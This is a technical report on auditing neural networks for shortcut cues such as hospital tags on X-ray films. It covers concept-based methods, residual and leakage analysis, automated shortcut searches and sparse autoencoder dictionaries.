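Yeh and colleagues also tested directly whether the model relies on the concepts. For each concept, they added five typical phrases to the end of every movie review in the test set. The average prediction, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, was 0.516 before the edits. Phrases from the two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, phrases from the two positive concepts raised it to 0.594 and 0.678, and random sentences changed it only slightly, to 0.498.

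The network therefore responds to all four concepts, but not in proportion to their ConceptSHAP shares. The concept with the largest share, 0.306, moved the prediction much less than the other negative concept, whose share was 0.280. The researchers suggest that the first concept helps with mildly negative sentences, which would add to accuracy without strongly affecting any one review.

This experiment tests reliance on the listed concepts. To detect reliance on anything else, the auditor has to keep the listed concepts fixed and change the rest. Debot and Marra do this for models with a side channel. They replace the side channel's value with one that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, and count how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction stays the same on 60% of inputs, the model needs the side channel for the other 40%. Models trained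 only for accuracy depended heavily on the side channel. Because the measure is an average, it could miss a rare shortcut.

An ordinary network has no separate side channel to switch off, but the auditor could keep a film's concept scores and replace the rest of the network's activations with those from another film, chosen at random. If half the films are tagged, the tag-reading network would change its diagnosis about half the time, and she would know that something unlisted was affecting the diagnosis.

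As with TCAV's nudges, the mixed activations may be ones that no real film would produce. Kumar and Ahuja raise this objection to methods that delete concepts, since a network can behave unpredictably on such activations. A changed diagnosis might therefore reflect the unrealistic mixture rather than an unlisted cue. The auditor could keep the mixtures realistic by swapping only between films of similar joints, but in the engineer's archive those films nearly always match on the tag as well, so the diagnosis would hardly ever change.

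## What can be learned from the part the concepts leave unexplained?

In an ordinary network, an auditor cannot easily separate what the listed concepts cover from everything else. Some models keep the two apart by design and add them up at the end:

$$\text{output} = \text{concept part} + \text{residual part}$$

The concept part uses only the image's scores on named concepts, while the residual part can use anything else the network has computed. An auditor can switch off the residual part and see which diagnoses change. She may then find a cue that nobody listed by examining the films whose diagnoses changed.

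### Models with a separate residual

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) shows how to build such a model from a finished network. The developer scores each image on the named concepts and trains a simple classifier on those scores. She then freezes this classifier and trains a linear one, the residual, on the full activations to make up for whatever the concepts miss. The prediction is the sum of the two classifiers' outputs. She can measure how well the concepts predict on their own by dropping the residual.

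The new model keeps the original network's layers up to the activations but replaces the final step that turns them into a diagnosis. If the engineer builds such a model from her knee network and finds that its residual hardly matters, she still doesn't know how the original network used the hospital tag. Her finding is useful only if the hospital switches to the new model.

How much a residual adds depends on the concept list. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added linear residuals to several models and found only a minor improvement in average performance. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a large improvement when they shortened the list. On a task of recognising 50 kinds of animal with all 85 concepts, a model with a residual reached 92.8% accuracy and one without reached 91.9%. With only nine concepts, the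 model with a residual reached 91.8% and the one without reached 68.4%. A linear classifier that received the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so the residual model must have used other information.

In most residual models, correcting a concept leaves the residual as it was. Marcou and colleagues instead treat the concept values $z_c$ and the residual values as jointly Gaussian, so that a correction to one shifts the expected value of the other. If someone corrects all the concepts, the residual's new mean is

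$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the means of the concepts and the residual before the correction, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept's value by 2 raises the residual's mean by 1. This helps a doctor who wants a correction to update the residual too, but it complicates an audit. If the engineer corrects "bone spur" and the grade changes, part of the change may be due to the shift in the residual, so she should hold the residual fixed when she tests the concept.

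A large residual can also make the concepts almost irrelevant. When Marcou and colleagues raised the number of residual values from 20 to 500, correcting the concepts barely changed a bird classifier's accuracy. Corrections affected accuracy again once they added a training penalty for mistakes that remained after all the concepts had been corrected. However, a strong response to corrections does not show that the residual is unimportant. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to its concepts and still get a lot of information from its side channel.

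### The leftover part of a finished network

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) separates out a residual without retraining. The method groups similar activations from the network's last hidden layer and treats each group as a concept. Each concept is a subspace that can have dozens of dimensions, rather than a single direction as in TCAV. The residual is the subspace at right angles to all the concept subspaces.

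Any activation vector $\phi$ splits in exactly one way into a piece $\phi^l$ for each concept and a leftover piece $\phi^\perp$. The last layer only multiplies activations by the class's weights $w$ and adds a constant, so the class score splits in the same way:

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^\perp \cdot w$$

For one photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to correspond to windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The part they left unexplained mainly covered the background and slightly lowered the score for "police van".

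The method also measures how much of the class's weights the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Here $w^\perp$ is the part of the weights that lies in the leftover subspace. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", $\eta$ was 0.89 for one network and 0.49 for another with the same architecture but a different training procedure, so the same number of concepts can leave very different amounts unexplained in two models of the same design.

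Unlike the completeness score, $\eta$ depends on the weights and not on predictions. Suppose a class has a weight of 3 on a concept direction and 1 on a leftover direction, so $\eta$ is 0.9. If a film has an activation of 1 on the concept direction and 5 on the leftover direction, the concept adds 3 to the score and the leftover adds 5. The leftover can therefore outweigh the concept in a decision even when $\eta$ is high, so an auditor needs to check the leftover's contribution on each film.

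Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) tested their concepts by erasing them from images and measuring how fast accuracy fell, but they did not erase the leftover regions. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same leftover subspace but builds the concepts from segmented objects to make them easier to recognise. In both methods, a person still has to work out what each concept means. The concept subspaces in the 2023 study had 44 dimensions on average, so one that looks like "joint narrowing" might also contain the hospital tag.

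### Removing the residual

To search the residual for a shortcut, the engineer can extend Debot and Marra's side-channel test to four steps:

1. Replace the residual with its average over the training films.
2. Count the diagnoses that change.
3. Look through the affected films, and cluster them if there are many.
4. Test each candidate cue by editing it into or out of films and running the full model.

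Suppose her model adds 2 to the score for "severe" if the joint is narrowed and subtracts 2 if it is not. The residual adds 2.5 if the film has a tag and subtracts 2.5 if it doesn't. The model diagnoses severe arthritis when the total is above zero. Half of her 10,000 films have tags, and half of the patients have severe arthritis. Joint narrowing always matches the true diagnosis, but the tag does not match it on 120 films, the conflict cases. The residual averages zero, so removing it leaves only the concept part.

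| Film | Number | Concept part | Residual | Diagnosis with residual | Diagnosis without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | 4,940 | −2 | −2.5 | Not severe | Not severe |
| Healthy, tag | 60 | −2 | +2.5 | Severe | Not severe |
| Diseased, tag | 4,940 | +2 | +2.5 | Severe | Severe |
| Diseased, no tag | 60 | +2 | −2.5 | Not severe | Severe |

When the engineer removes the residual, 120 diagnoses (1.2%) change. These are exactly the conflict cases, and she can find them without knowing any patient's true diagnosis. An ordinary error analysis would also include films with wrong labels, which would make the pattern harder to see. If she suspects the tag, she can paste it onto healthy films and check whether the diagnosis changes.

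She can also use the count to bound how often the residual determines a prediction. If removing the residual changes 1.2% of sampled predictions, it determines about 1.2% of them, provided that the concept part carries no unnamed information. With 10,000 randomly sampled films, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 1.4%. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a wider interval. For 1,000 inputs, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed 1.2% could mean a true rate of up to 5.5%. Their worked example gives the margin as 2 points.

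The bound applies only to films like those she sampled. At the clinic that tags every film, the same residual would decide the diagnosis of every healthy patient. She could miss this even with the clinic's own films if she replaced each film's residual with their average. The residual is 2.5 on every film there, so the average is also 2.5 and the replacement would change nothing.

The 1.2% also doesn't measure how strongly the model relies on the tag. In an archive without conflict cases, removal would change no diagnoses, but the residual would still move every score by 2.5 points. She should therefore record the change in each score as well as any change in diagnosis.

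A large residual, like a low completeness score, may come from valid signs that the auditor forgot to list. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) calls such signs "unknown concepts" and distinguishes them from shortcuts. Editing can show that the model relies on a cue, but a radiologist has to judge whether the cue is valid.

Sometimes the residual carries no missing concept. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is the exclusive-or of two listed concepts. If the part of the model that predicts from the concepts is linear, it cannot compute this label, so the model passes combinations of the two concepts through the side channel. Removing the side channel would change many predictions even though the concept list is complete. In their experiments, models also used the side channel when it was unnecessary.

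Training can reduce this reliance on the side channel with little loss of accuracy, leaving the auditor much less unnamed material to examine. Debot and Marra penalized a model during training whenever its predictions with and without the side channel differed. Without the penalty, a linear model that judged whether a celebrity looked young gave many of its largest weights to unnamed side-channel values. Adding the penalty shifted large weights to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

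If the affected films have nothing obvious in common, she can study the residual itself. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a method that learns residual directions with unclear meanings and uses them to find concepts missing from the list. Marcou and colleagues suggest comparing how each residual value varies with the known concepts, but they leave interpreting the residual to future work.

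### When unnamed information travels through the concepts

The bound fails if a concept's score also contains information about something else. Suppose a model gives "bone spur" a score of 0.9 on tagged films with a spur and 0.8 on untagged films with one. On films without a spur, it gives 0.2 if there is a tag and 0.1 if there isn't. Rounded to 0 or 1, these scores are correct about bone spurs on every film. But a small neural network that turns concept scores into a diagnosis could use the unrounded values to recover the tag. The diagnosis could then depend entirely on the tag, and removing the residual would not change it.

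This is leakage. Researchers define it using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the label. As Espinosa Zarlenga sets out, task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

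Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

In the example, suppose half of the patients have arthritis, the tag matches the diagnosis on every film, and bone spurs appear on 80% of films with arthritis and 20% of films without it. Knowing whether a spur is present gives 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis. Knowing the model's score gives 1 bit, because the score reveals the tag. The task leakage is the difference, 0.72 bits.

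The engineer can calculate this without having thought of the tag. She needs only the true diagnoses, the true concept values and the model's scores, so a leakage test can reveal that information she hasn't named is passing through a named concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced scores for both kinds of leakage and found that they strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts.

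*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) applied similar scores to a model that sorts news articles by their text and pictures. Concepts that the model detected poorly had more task leakage, and concepts with more task leakage tended to have more inter-concept leakage. Adding a penalty for task leakage during training greatly reduced leakage.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that the bound holds, because task leakage is defined for one concept at a time, and two concept scores can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. A high leakage score does not prove reliance either, because the model may encode the tag in a concept's score without using it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tests the effect on the output more directly. It compares matched inputs that differ on one concept and measures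 how much the values assigned to the other concepts change the output, which should be very little in a faithful model.

A simple precaution is to round each concept's score to 0 or 1 before the model uses it, as Debot and Marra do. In the example, this removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, which carried the information about the tag. A model could still pass on that information by predicting a bone spur whenever it detects a tag, but then its concept predictions would be wrong on many films, and the engineer could notice.

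Long lists of concepts with unrounded scores are especially risky because, as with the completeness score, even random directions can together determine a layer's activations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can take far fewer directions than there are activations. If a layer has 2,000 activations that vary in only 50 dimensions, 50 random concepts are enough. An engineer who keeps adding concepts may therefore see the residual's influence shrink without having named what the model uses, because the concept scores now encode the tag.

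### Should leakage be removed?

Most researchers in this field think models should leak as little as possible. They argue that leakage can make the effects of correcting a concept unpredictable, prevents users from following the model's reasoning, and makes it easier for a model to learn shortcuts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In one experiment, models had to identify 200 bird species using only 22 of the 112 available concepts. A model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed activations reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

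The extra information did not seem to change how the hybrid used its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as when the model without leakage was trained twice from different random starting points (4.45). The overlap fell to 2.01 without the training penalty, which is the same kind that Marcou and colleagues use.

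Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the residual preserves all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in a part of the model that a user can change separately. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes an intermediate position: task leakage can be useful if it is well controlled, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

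The first condition is a problem for an auditor. In the engineer's archive, the tag predicts the diagnosis in a way the listed concepts do not fully explain, so a residual that preserves all the missing information about the label must preserve the tag. Benign leakage in this sense can include a shortcut, and the gain in accuracy may come partly from it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the worry about shortcuts as legitimate but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks.

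Part of the disagreement is about the definition of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a separate side channel as leakage, while in this report leakage means extra information inside a concept's own score. By this report's definition, the hybrid's 500 extra activations are a residual rather than leakage, and an auditor can switch them off.

On the usual view, an auditor should insist that concept scores carry no extra information, so that the removal test covers everything unnamed. A model with no residual may then be too inaccurate to deploy. If the auditor accepts Espinosa Zarlenga's argument, she should allow unnamed information but require the developer to keep it in a separate residual. A model with rounded concept scores and a removable residual would meet both demands. Models that represent each concept by a long list of numbers, and mix the concept with other information, are the hard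 cases. They can be accurate and respond well to corrections, but they have no separate part for the auditor to remove.

### How a missing concept distorts the others

Keeping the remainder separate does not guarantee that the results for the listed concepts are right. Suppose a network's score rises by 0.2 for each unit of joint narrowing and by 0.5 for each unit of a cue that the auditor has not listed. In her films, the unlisted cue rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of narrowing. If she estimates the effect of narrowing by regression on these films, she gets

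$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

Her estimate is three times the true effect. The error can also hide a real effect. If the unlisted cue instead fell by 0.4 for each unit of narrowing, the estimate would be $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$, and she would conclude that the network ignores narrowing.

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tried to correct this bias with the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. It takes the network's activations and subtracts everything a linear model can predict from the listed concepts. The remainder forms "pseudo-concepts", which stand in for the missing ones. The method then fits a linear model of the network's output to the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

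They tested it on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, so the true effect of each change on a network's output was known. They then hid one or two of the four concepts from the explanation methods. For one language model with two concepts hidden, its average error was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a regression that used only the remaining concepts. A method trained on the rewritten reviews did about as well, with an error of 1.01.

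However, the pseudo-concepts cannot remove the bias in the example. Subtracting what narrowing predicts from the unlisted cue leaves a remainder $e$, so the cue equals 0.8 × narrowing + $e$. The network's score is then

$$0.2 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.5 \times (0.8 \times \text{narrowing} + e) = 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.5\,e$$

The linear model now fits perfectly, but it still gives narrowing an effect of 0.6, because the subtraction assigns everything the two share to the listed concept. The smaller errors on the reviews probably have another cause. Gao and Chen estimate an effect by predicting the output after a change and subtracting the network's actual output before the change. Pseudo-concepts make the prediction for each review more accurate, which reduces the error even if the estimated effect of a concept stays the same.

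Reanalyzing the same films cannot solve this without further assumptions. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that when an effect is not identifiable, two causal models can produce the same observed data but imply different effects. Here, a network with effects of 0.2 and 0.5 produces the same scores as one with effects of 0.6 for narrowing and 0.5 for an unrelated cue $e$.

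Later work takes different approaches. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) includes unknown factors in its causal model but changes only the named concepts, because changing factors that nobody can observe or interpret would not be informative. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite questions so that a chosen concept changes, then measures how the studied model's answers change. This avoids relying on correlations among existing inputs.

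The engineer can do the same because she can run the network on any film. If she edits a film to narrow the joint by one unit and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.2, whether or not she knows about the unlisted cue. If her edit also changes that cue, her estimate will be wrong again.

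## How do methods search for shortcuts without a list?

Editing films tells the engineer whether her network relies on a cue, but she has to think of the cue first. Several methods try to do this part for her by generating candidate cues from the data or from explanations of the model. Unlike slice discovery, they don't need the model to make mistakes. Most of them follow some or all of the same loop:

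1. Generate candidate cues.
2. Check whether each candidate predicts the label in the data.
3. Check whether the model relies on it, ideally by editing it into or out of inputs.
4. Have a person judge whether the cue is valid evidence.

A search first generates candidate cues, and its later steps only remove some of them, so it can't find a cue that it never generates. Each method can generate only certain kinds of cue, and that range acts as an unwritten list. A shortcut outside the range goes untested, just like one that an auditor leaves out of a concept audit.

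### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early version of this search. Their method computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and clusters them. A person then looks through a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps.

They tried it on an image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small line of text in a corner. The horse heatmaps formed four clusters: one centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

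The clustering found the tag, which the researchers could already see in individual heatmaps. It also found a shortcut they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that a search can find a shortcut nobody anticipated.

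Clustering heatmaps implicitly limits the search to cues that keep appearing in the same part of the image. The tag formed two clusters because its position differed between upright and wide pictures. If a hospital put its tag in a different place on every film, the heatmaps might not form a cluster. A blur over the whole film might not give the heatmaps a distinctive shape either. Achara and colleagues add that the clusters do not separate shortcuts from valid evidence, so a person still has to inspect them.

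### Cutting images into candidate concepts

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues automated the choice of concepts for TCAV in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Their method, ACE, takes 50 images of a class and cuts each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It runs every segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters, and calculates a TCAV score for each cluster it keeps. For basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

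ACE can find only cues that occupy a group of pixels, and it also discards rare ones. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster in any of these cases:

- The segments come from more than 25 images.
- They come from more than 12 images, and there are more than 50 of them.
- There are more than 100 of them.

A tag on a fifth of the pictures would appear in about 10 of the 50, and ACE would keep it only if it yielded more than 10 segments per tagged picture. So ACE would probably have discarded the horse tag. It would probably keep the engineer's tag, which is on nearly all her films of severe arthritis, as long as the segmentation cut it out cleanly.

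After cutting out a segment, ACE surrounds it with grey because the network needs a full-sized input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the choice of filler can bias the results, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) raises a similar concern about image segments.

### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the first three steps of the loop for text classifiers. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

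The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4o, batches drawn from 5,000 training examples without their labels, and asked it for surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not needed for the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One pattern is true if the second sentence contains a word such as "never", "no" or "not". This produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the researchers' software removed duplicates and faulty code.

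The next step tests whether each pattern predicts a label, using the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of examples matching the pattern that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share of the other examples that have it. "Contradiction" was the right label for 53% of the pairs that matched the negation pattern and about 28% of the others, an odds ratio of about 2.9. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, first on 70% of the examples and then on the 30% held back for replication. Ravuru and Srivastava then merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the best scores.

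The test for reliance starts with conflict cases, which match the pattern but have a different correct label. A pattern is tested further if the model predicts the label associated with the pattern more often on conflict cases than on examples without the pattern. GPT-4o then rewrites matching examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label.

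By this test, BERT, a widely used language model, exploited nine of the ten patterns, and a later version called RoBERTa exploited six. The largest effect came from pairs that share more than two words, where rewriting lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points. When an example matched several patterns, the rewrite removed them together, so each drop may overstate the effect of a single pattern.

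By this test, neither model exploited the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10. That pattern matches pairs with a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because they had only 27 usable examples and estimated that their test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that BERT did exploit.

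The patterns also helped with retraining. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share many words, though the first sentence often doesn't imply the second. Retraining with a method that discounts what the patterns alone can predict raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4%, barely above chance, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

In each of two collections of film reviews, the search again found ten patterns that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Only five in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples for the reliance test, and BERT exploited none of them. All were sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent". BERT may have exploited none because the rewritten reviews had to stay just as positive or negative, so other wording still gave the answer. This is more likely than the reason Ravuru and Srivastava gave for expecting the result,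 that such words are what the task measures, since a model that judges sentiment should respond to sentiment words. The result therefore shows that BERT did not need those particular words, but the test did not cover cues unrelated to sentiment.

The toxicity results show why a person has to judge whether a pattern is valid evidence. In a collection of online comments, the search flagged ten patterns as spurious, and both models relied on all ten. Most were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points, was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would accept as evidence of toxicity.

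UNMASK has a hidden list, which consists of the patterns that GPT-4o proposes and can write as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this list leaves out topic, style and anything that depends on meaning. Repeating the search with a different language model gave a similar top ten, but two of the patterns that compare the two sentences were missing.

The filters narrow the range further. One optional filter drops any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. In the earlier example with 500 conflict cases, 95% of the diseased patients' films had the tag, so this filter would have dropped it. If an archive has no conflict cases, the first reliance check cannot be run.

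### Searching through captions

Images and sounds are harder to describe in code, so some methods have another model put them into words. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rank images by how well they match a query. Its method captions every image, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and checks which are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. For the query "person", one model favoured images captioned as showing an Asian woman, by 18.7 percentage points.

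Parent and colleagues prove that the captions can be inaccurate without reversing the direction of a result. If the captioner mentions a feature on a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in frequency between the top-ranked images and the whole collection. Suppose a tag is 20 points more common among the top-ranked images. A captioner that mentions it on 60% of tagged images and 10% of untagged ones gives an observed difference of 10 points, which is too small but in the right direction. If the captioner never mentions tags, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however strongly the model favours tagged images. The captioner's vocabulary is the hidden list. The proof also assumes that the captioner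 is equally accurate on both sets of images.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* uses captions to search for the background sounds described earlier. The method divides each clip into 100-millisecond segments, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then gives the most important tenth of the clip to six captioning models, which describe the sounds in words. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class, and the method keeps a concept if at least three of the six captioning models support it.

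| Training clips | Did the classifier learn the background sound? | Concepts found (captioners in agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Applause with laughter | Yes | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Cars with male speech | Yes | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid with female speech | Yes | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Birds with wind | Yes | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Dogs with clocks | No | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

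The search clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts and correctly reported nothing about clocks. For birds with wind, it returned only "continuous sound", although the classifier's score fell from 0.889 to 0.713 on clips without wind. A person listening to the clips could still recognise the wind. Only one of the six captioners named it, so the rule that filters out captioners' mistakes removed "wind" as well.

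The search also returned "beep" and "crowd noise" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Half of the clips contained music, which can sound like a beep when cut short. The study presents these concepts as a sign that the method can discover unexpected shortcuts, but it does not report testing whether removing the music or crowd noise changes the classifier's predictions.

This method has an implicit list, limited to sounds that stand out in short segments, that the captioners can name, and that are unique to one class. It might miss a steady hum from a recording device, because the hum may not stand out in any short segment. It might also miss a sound that misleads the classifier about two classes, because that sound may not count as unique to either.

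### Letting a language model guess

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for influences on language models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might matter. It then writes two versions of many applications, changing one attribute between the versions, and the researchers compare the tested model's decisions on each. They report an attribute only if it changes decisions significantly and the tested model rarely cites it in its written reasoning.

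Across seven models, the search found both documented influences, such as gender and race, and some that earlier manual work had not covered. One model was 4 percentage points more likely to select applicants for interview if their résumés showed Spanish ability, although the job description did not mention languages. Two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

Arcuschin and colleagues say that the search can't test a bias that the proposing model doesn't suggest, and that users must judge whether an influence is legitimate. They also planted secret biases through written instructions, and the search detected 85% of them. It missed the other six because the check on the tested model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the model had mentioned the bias. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the proposing model fails to suggest the right attribute.

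### What an empty result means

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of their search to pairs of chatbot answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidates predicted which answer was preferred. They say they cannot tell from the search whether there were no surface patterns or only ones their code could not express.

An empty result is therefore a clean concept audit of the candidates the search generated. It is more informative than a clean result on the engineer's own short list, because the search may generate hundreds of cues she would not think of. But to conclude that there are no shortcuts, she would still have to assume that the generated list is complete.

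The search can also miss a cue that it generates. Arcuschin and colleagues divide their significance threshold by the number of candidates to limit false alarms. With 100 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0005, so a longer list makes a weak influence harder to confirm. When they ran the loan search five times on one model, it found a gender bias every time but missed a preference for proficient English once.

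### Why finding a known bias again is weak evidence

Researchers usually test these methods on shortcuts they already know about. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which extracts candidate concepts from a model's activations, uses three standard benchmarks with well-known shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which patterns each exploits. Parent and colleagues point out that their method extracts "water" and "trees" from the Waterbirds pictures. This shows only that the captions mention the backgrounds, not that a model relies on them.

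When a language model proposes candidate shortcuts, it may be reproducing ones described in its training data. Researchers described the negation and word-overlap patterns in 2018 and 2019, and GPT-4o's training data probably included their papers. Hiding the labels does not prevent this. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make scientific discoveries, also acknowledges that it can keep published conclusions out of the task but can't prove that the papers were absent from a model's training data.

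Known shortcuts, like planted ones, are an unrepresentative sample of all shortcuts. A search with the same blind spots as people would find every known shortcut and no others. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in language models that grade answers, discards any bias already in its library so that it doesn't count as a discovery. However, a bias missing from the library may still be familiar to researchers.

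Evidence is stronger when a method finds a cue that nobody had described and an edit confirms it, as with the padding around the aeroplanes. *Sebra* (2025) reports two previously unknown correlations in datasets that researchers had built around known shortcuts: the colour of cars in one and of birds in the other. People found these by looking through images that the method had ranked. Such cases prove that a search can find cues its designers did not expect, but they don't show how often this happens.

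In the toxicity experiment, UNMASK recovered six of the eight identity groups labelled in the dataset and missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava could count those misses only because the labels already existed.

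## Can a learned feature dictionary replace the list?

The searches described so far could only test cues that someone or something could express in code, describe in a caption or guess. A feature dictionary takes its candidates from the audited network itself. It is a large set of directions that an algorithm learns from the network's activations without labels, and people name the directions afterwards. If the knee network represents the hospital tag, its dictionary may contain a feature for the tag even though nobody thought of tags.

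### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few features at a time. Let $x$ be the $D$ activations at one layer. An encoder turns them into $M$ scores, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$, then keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

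ReLU replaces any negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the scores that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimize the reconstruction loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Another version replaces the top-k step with a penalty on the sum of the scores.

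In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain why the scores should be sparse. A collection of texts or images may cover a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence or picture contains only a few. Forcing the autoencoder to use few features per input often produces features that each match a single concept.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $K$ is 1. For simplicity, the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the input. The input (3.1, 4) gives scores of 3.1, 4 and 5.06. The encoder keeps only the third, and the decoder returns about (3.04, 4.05), which is close to the input. Without the third direction, the encoder would keep the score of 4 and the decoder would return (0, 4), losing the first activation.

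People name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it scores highest. Large dictionaries have too many features to name by hand, so researchers often show a language model some high-scoring and some low-scoring texts and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common.

### The audit, step by step

With a dictionary, the engineer can audit her network in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the output, and rank the features.
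2. Name the highest-ranked features from the films that activate them.
3. Judge whether each one is valid evidence of arthritis.
4. Remove the suspect features and check whether the diagnoses change.

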